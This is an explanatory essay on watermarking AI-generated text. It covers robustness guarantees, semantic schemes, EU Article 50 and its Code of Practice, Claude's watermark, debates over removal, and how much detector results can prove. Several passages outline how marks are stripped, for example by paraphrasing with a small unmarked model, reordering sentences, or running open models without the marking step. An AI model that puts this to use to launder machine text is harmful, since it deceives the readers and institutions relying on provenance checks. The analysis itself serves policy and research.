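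Cryptographers have been improving weak watermarks for text. Mazor and colleagues built an undetectable scheme that survives the random replacement of just under half the tokens. The text must be long enough, and a fixed share of its tokens must each carry one bit of choice, as when two words are equally likely. Most earlier schemes with comparable guarantees needed more choice per token for larger vocabularies, roughly 16 bits for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The new scheme relies on a standard assumption that certain noisy equations are hard to solve. Its guarantee covers replacements at random places. If the attacker can choose where to insert, delete and replace tokens, the scheme survives only a small constant share of edits, and the proof needs a less standard assumption.

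The scheme of Lin and colleagues shows how unforgeability can conflict with strong watermarking. The scheme is robust, in that its detector flags any text close to one of the model's outputs, measured by the number of differing symbols. It is also unforgeable, meaning that nobody can produce a text that is far from all the outputs they have seen and still have it flagged. If a student rewrites a marked essay until it is far from the original but just as good, a strong watermark would have to flag the new essay, which an unforgeable one must not do. With this measure of closeness, a developer who wants protection against false attribution has to give up strong watermarking, whether or not the random walk mixes.

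### Putting the watermark in the meaning

Semantic watermarks, which put the signal in the content, are meant to survive rewording. *SemTrace* (2026) describes an early one, SemStamp, in which a second model represents each sentence as a point in a space where sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The secret key marks some regions of this space, and the program keeps generating candidate sentences until one falls in a marked region. A paraphrase should land near the original and often in the same region.

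Rewriting a whole paragraph can defeat such schemes by changing the order of the sentences. Huo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *SAMark*, use marked regions that don't depend on sentence order. They report detection rates of up to 90.2% at a 1% false positive rate after paragraph-level paraphrasing, and an average improvement of more than 30% over the best earlier scheme. The 90.2% is far above the 8.3% in *RMCW*, but the two teams used different texts and paraphrases. *SemField* (2026) proves that reordering intact sentences leaves its score unchanged and that inserting or deleting sentences can change it only by a limited amount.

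A watermark designed to use meaning may not depend on it. *Perturbation, Not Provenance* (2026) examines a watermark that pushes a model's internal activity in a secret direction, in the hope that a meaningful direction would leave a trace that survives paraphrasing. A random direction was just as detectable as a meaningful one, so the signal had little to do with meaning.

In the post's terms, all of these are still weak watermarks, because their guarantees and tests cover changes that roughly preserve meaning. But they make Harel-Canada's result on mixing much more important. If the key is in the content, a walk that never leaves the original content keeps traces of the watermark along with traces of the text. To remove the watermark, the attacker would have to move from one good argument or plot to another, and the walks made little progress at that.

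An attacker can also leave the model less content to choose. The detection guarantee in *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* holds only if the model's answers to a prompt vary enough in meaning. Dividing the space of meanings more finely makes the scheme's mark easier to detect, but also easier for a small change to disturb. A student who supplies a detailed outline leaves the model little freedom except in the wording, and paraphrasing weakens watermarks in the wording most. But the student has to come up with the outline, which for many essays is a good part of the work.

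## Are removable watermarks worth requiring?

Edelman and colleagues end their post by advising lawmakers to base future rules on "realistic assessments" of what watermarks can do. They don't conclude that developers should give up on watermarks, and Zhang and colleagues list several uses for a weak one. It can keep AI text out of training data, make cheating and misinformation more expensive or inconvenient, and help trace the exact text or image that carries it.

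A company filtering AI-generated text out of its training data usually faces no attacker. Most of the text it collects comes from people who never thought about watermarks, so a mark that survives copying and light editing should catch most of what was watermarked. Whether a watermark deters cheats depends on how much trouble they will take to remove it. A removable mark offers little against organised disinformation, where who sent a message often matters more than whether a machine wrote it. A forged statement from a central bank does the same damage even if a person wrote it. The bank can help people detect forgeries by cryptographically signing its real statements.

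### What European law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable format so that it can be detected as artificial. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, the technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may take into account the cost, the limits of each type of content and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

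If "robust" meant a strong watermark, the law would require something that Zhang and colleagues consider impossible. The qualifier prevents this because it exempts providers from requirements that are impossible to meet. Article 50 is therefore best read as requiring a weak watermark, but it doesn't specify which changes the watermark has to survive.

Most of the detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which companies can sign to show that they comply. For images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs, signatories normally need both an imperceptible watermark and a signed record in the file's metadata. Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. Very short texts are exempt, but plain text of more than 200 tokens must be marked, even though detection may be less reliable for plain text.

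The Code requires marks to keep working in conditions "covering both common alterations and adversarial attacks, to the extent technically feasible". The common alterations include cropping and compression for images, and word substitution, paraphrasing and repeated translation for text. This standard calls only for a weak watermark, but it is still demanding, since no scheme compared in *RMCW* withstood strong paraphrasing.

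The Code is less strict about deliberate attacks. Providers must assess how well their marks resist removal, but they choose which attacks count as plausible, and the Code sets no minimum level of resistance. They are to measure resistance by whether the detector can tell that someone has tampered with a mark. This works for a signed record, where any change to the file breaks the signature, but it makes little sense for a text watermark, because a text that has lost its mark looks like any unmarked text.

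The duty may also become stricter, because it follows the state of the art. If semantic watermarks such as SAMark work at scale, a regulator could argue that a watermark in the wording is no longer enough. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test their watermarks against benchmarks of their own.

National authorities do most of the enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, so there has hardly been time for a case to test what "robust" means.

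California's law, which took effect the same day, is narrower than the European one. Aaronson points out that it requires watermarks only for audiovisual content and exempts text, though CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, calls the two laws very similar.

### Claude's watermark since August 2026

Anthropic signed the Code in July 2026 and announced in August that new Claude models would mark their text with a version of SynthID-Text. The company applies the mark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it by region. It adds the mark at the model level, so text from the Claude app, the API and cloud partners such as Amazon all carries it.

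A model-level watermark goes further than the law requires. Article 50 exempts systems that only assist with standard editing, and the Commission's guidelines exclude source code, but a model-level watermark appears wherever Claude has a free choice of words, including in a program's comments.

Anthropic says its detector only estimates how likely it is that Claude had a part in a text. It can't confirm that a person wrote the text or recognise the output of another company's model. Short passages, and those Claude only lightly proofread, may contain too few of its choices to register. Light editing probably won't remove the mark completely, but replacing every word will, and Anthropic adds that whether the text is still AI-generated is then debatable. That is a fair point if a person does the rewriting, but in the 2023 attack a small language model did it.

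By early December, the list in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* covered 19 models, including many from before August, though six of the older ones may not mark text reliably under some settings. Access to the detector has widened more slowly. Anthropic offers it in a private preview to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, and to some companies that must check their own output. The public can use a free tool to check files for signed records, but has no tool to check text for the watermark. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, noted in November that most people still couldn't test for it.

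OpenAI's position is less clear. Its leaders once decided against using Aaronson's scheme, mainly because they feared that customers would dislike the idea and switch to a rival that didn't watermark. After Anthropic's announcement, Aaronson wrote that OpenAI seemed to be planning to follow. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also expected it to follow but thought it would miss the deadline.

### Cheap, but against whom?

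Mowshowitz defends watermarking in *AI Text Watermarking Is Free And Good*. He first argues that it needs to do only a little good to be worth having, because it adds almost nothing to the cost of running a model and users of Google's Gemini noticed no difference.

OpenAI's earlier refusal to watermark its text is an argument for making watermarks compulsory. A company that marks its text while its rivals don't may lose customers who don't want to be caught using AI, so each company has a reason to wait for the others. A law that binds them all removes that reason. Aaronson had hoped that California would pass such a law, and he now thanks the EU for passing one.

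Both men accept that people can remove the watermark. Mowshowitz replies that few will bother, citing experience with Pangram, a commercial detector that works from style. Anyone could revise a text until Pangram classed it as human, but he observes that almost nobody does, and people get caught. The weakness in this evidence is that anyone who did revise a text until it passed would not show up among those caught. He also argues, independently of this evidence, that a student who strips a watermark has to make more effort and can no longer claim to have used AI innocently.

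Sean Goedecke takes the opposite view in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* (2026). He argues that even a small unmarked model on a laptop can paraphrase well enough, so technical users will remove the mark at will and others will find tools to do it for them. Raschka agrees that rewording with another model removes the mark but adds that it may make the text worse, because whoever does it can't see which words carry the signal and has to change many of them. The human reviews in Harel-Canada's experiments support Raschka's point about quality.

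Goedecke makes a more interesting argument about people who leave the watermark in. A later post, *AI text watermarking is not a big deal*, argues that careless users already give themselves away by their style, and that careful users who avoid that style would fail a Pangram check if anyone were suspicious enough to run one, so a watermark would catch almost nobody new. That may be right about who gets caught, but it leaves out the strength of the evidence. Both tests give only probabilities, as Goedecke says. But the developer can calculate a watermark's false positive rate in advance, which nobody can do for a style detector.

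Unmarked open models are a bigger problem for the law than watermark removal. The program adds the watermark as it draws each token, so anyone who runs a model on their own computer can skip that step. They don't need the quality oracle or random walk used in the paper's removal attack. Mowshowitz notes that the rule has no minimum model size and that the EU could in theory pursue even tiny open models. But the EU couldn't recall copies people have already downloaded.

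This dispute is about what ordinary users do, so another laboratory attack would do little to settle it. Researchers could promise students anonymity, ask them which of their essays a chatbot had helped to write, and run the detector on all of them. Mowshowitz would be right about students if most of the assisted essays still carried a mark a year or two after marking began, and Goedecke would be right if students had moved in large numbers to unmarked models or removal tools. We would learn little from either result about a state propaganda office, which can put in far more effort than a student.

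### Who may run the detector

Aaronson complains that Google heavily restricted access to its SynthID detector, so his academic colleagues couldn't use it to catch cheating, though Mowshowitz describes the same detector as public. Aaronson liked Claude's watermark partly because anyone would be able to check for it, which was not yet true in December.

A public detector also helps attackers, who can use it to check whether the mark is gone. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) reported that nobody could verify the claims of removal-tool sellers while Anthropic kept its detection methods private. Goedecke's argument that removal is trivial depends partly on the expectation that there will be a free public detector.

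The Code allows companies to limit text detection to verified experts, mainly because unreliable results might mislead the public. Companies must lift the restriction once better detectors become standard. By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their detection systems work together. One option is a shared service that passes each query to the right company's detector. This need not reveal any keys, so the rule doesn't force companies to publish how their watermarks work, although Goedecke feared such a rule would.

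If access to the detector is restricted, a university can apply for it and check an essay, but someone who receives a suspicious message can't check it, even though one of the Code's stated aims is to inform the people who see AI content. Researchers could measure how much secrecy protects a watermark by giving two groups of attackers the same marked texts and letting only one group query the detector, with a daily limit. If the queries barely helped that group, the case for keeping the public out would be weak.

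### What a result can prove

A positive result means that Claude probably chose many of the words, but it can't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who have Claude clean up, translate or format their own drafts could give them an AI signature. Light corrections will often leave too little of the watermark to detect, but in a translation Claude chooses every word. A student who writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it into English may get the same result as one who had Claude write the whole essay. A watermark could therefore bring back some of the unfairness to non-native speakers that critics see in style detectors.

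Brian Earp and three colleagues argue in *Watermarks are not the solution* (2026) that even a perfect detector might reveal little about how much a person contributed intellectually. European law doesn't treat the use of AI as misconduct. Publishers don't have to label AI text on matters of public interest if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, so a watermark in a newspaper article doesn't show that the newspaper broke the rules.

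Sceptics worry more about negative results, where a detector finds no watermark. Ziv (2026), in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, argues that these tools may create false confidence in content that passes as genuine. Mowshowitz concedes that a cheat who removes the mark could cite the negative result in their defence. Anthropic warns that a missing mark doesn't mean a text was written without AI.

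The value of a clean result depends on who produced the texts. Suppose a university receives 1,000 essays, 300 of them machine-written, and most of the cheats take no precautions. The detector catches 200 of the 300 and, at a 1% false positive rate, also flags 7 of the 700 honest essays. About 97% of the flagged essays are machine-written. Of the 793 essays that pass, 100 are machine-written, or about 13%, compared with 30% before the test. A clean result is therefore some evidence that the student wrote the essay, but not proof.

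Now suppose the 1,000 texts are political posts, and a well-funded group wrote 300 of them by machine and removed the watermark from all but 10. The detector flags those 10 and 7 honest posts, so only 59% of the flagged posts are machine-written. A clean result lowers the probability that a post is machine-written only from 30% to 29.5%. A platform that labelled the other 983 posts "no AI detected" would lend its credibility to 290 machine-written ones. A stricter threshold would flag fewer honest posts but wouldn't make clean results more informative.

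A rule could reasonably let a university treat a positive result as one piece of evidence, if it states the error rate, and forbid anyone to present a negative result as proof that a person wrote the text. The Code requires companies to measure their error rates but sets no maximum. Error rates for texts that people wrote and Claude then translated or edited would be especially useful, since these texts are likely to cause many of the disputes. Researchers could also test Ziv's worry by showing readers the same article with and without a notice that a detector found no mark, and measuring whether the notice makes them trust the article more.

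### Signed records of origin

The other layer in the Code, signed metadata, has almost the opposite strengths. The main open standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and is used by Anthropic, camera manufacturers and photo editors. The program that makes a file computes a hash of its contents, a short number that in practice changes if anything in the file does. It then signs the hash and the record of origin with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but producing a valid one requires the private key.

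A screenshot or a change of format can easily remove such a record, often by accident. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, the Code requires companies to prohibit deliberate removal in their terms and conditions. Such a ban won't stop someone who means to deceive.

Signed records therefore do little to expose people who hide their use of AI, but they are more useful to people who want to prove that something is genuine. A newspaper has no reason to remove the signature from its own photographs, and a forger passing off a fake as the newspaper's would have to add a valid signature, which the random walk can't do. The newspaper can also safely publish the public key for checking signatures, because it doesn't help anyone forge them.

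Goedecke suggests that people could trust a file with a valid record and be suspicious of one without. That would work only once most honest publishers signed their files. Until then, a missing record means about as little as a missing watermark. A valid signature also shows only who vouches for a file. For example, a camera that signs its photographs would also sign a photograph of a fake image on a screen.

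Signatures are of little use for chatbot text. A signature is attached to a file, so it is lost when someone pastes the words into an email. A newspaper could publish signed copies of its articles so that readers could check a quotation, but a student who hands in a chatbot's essay has no reason to supply the signature.

For text, the Code also mentions the option of logging a company's outputs and searching the log for a suspicious passage. This might catch paraphrases that have lost their watermark, but signatories can't rely on logging alone. To protect privacy, they must also let users control what goes into the log and how long it stays there, so a cheat could presumably keep an essay out of it.
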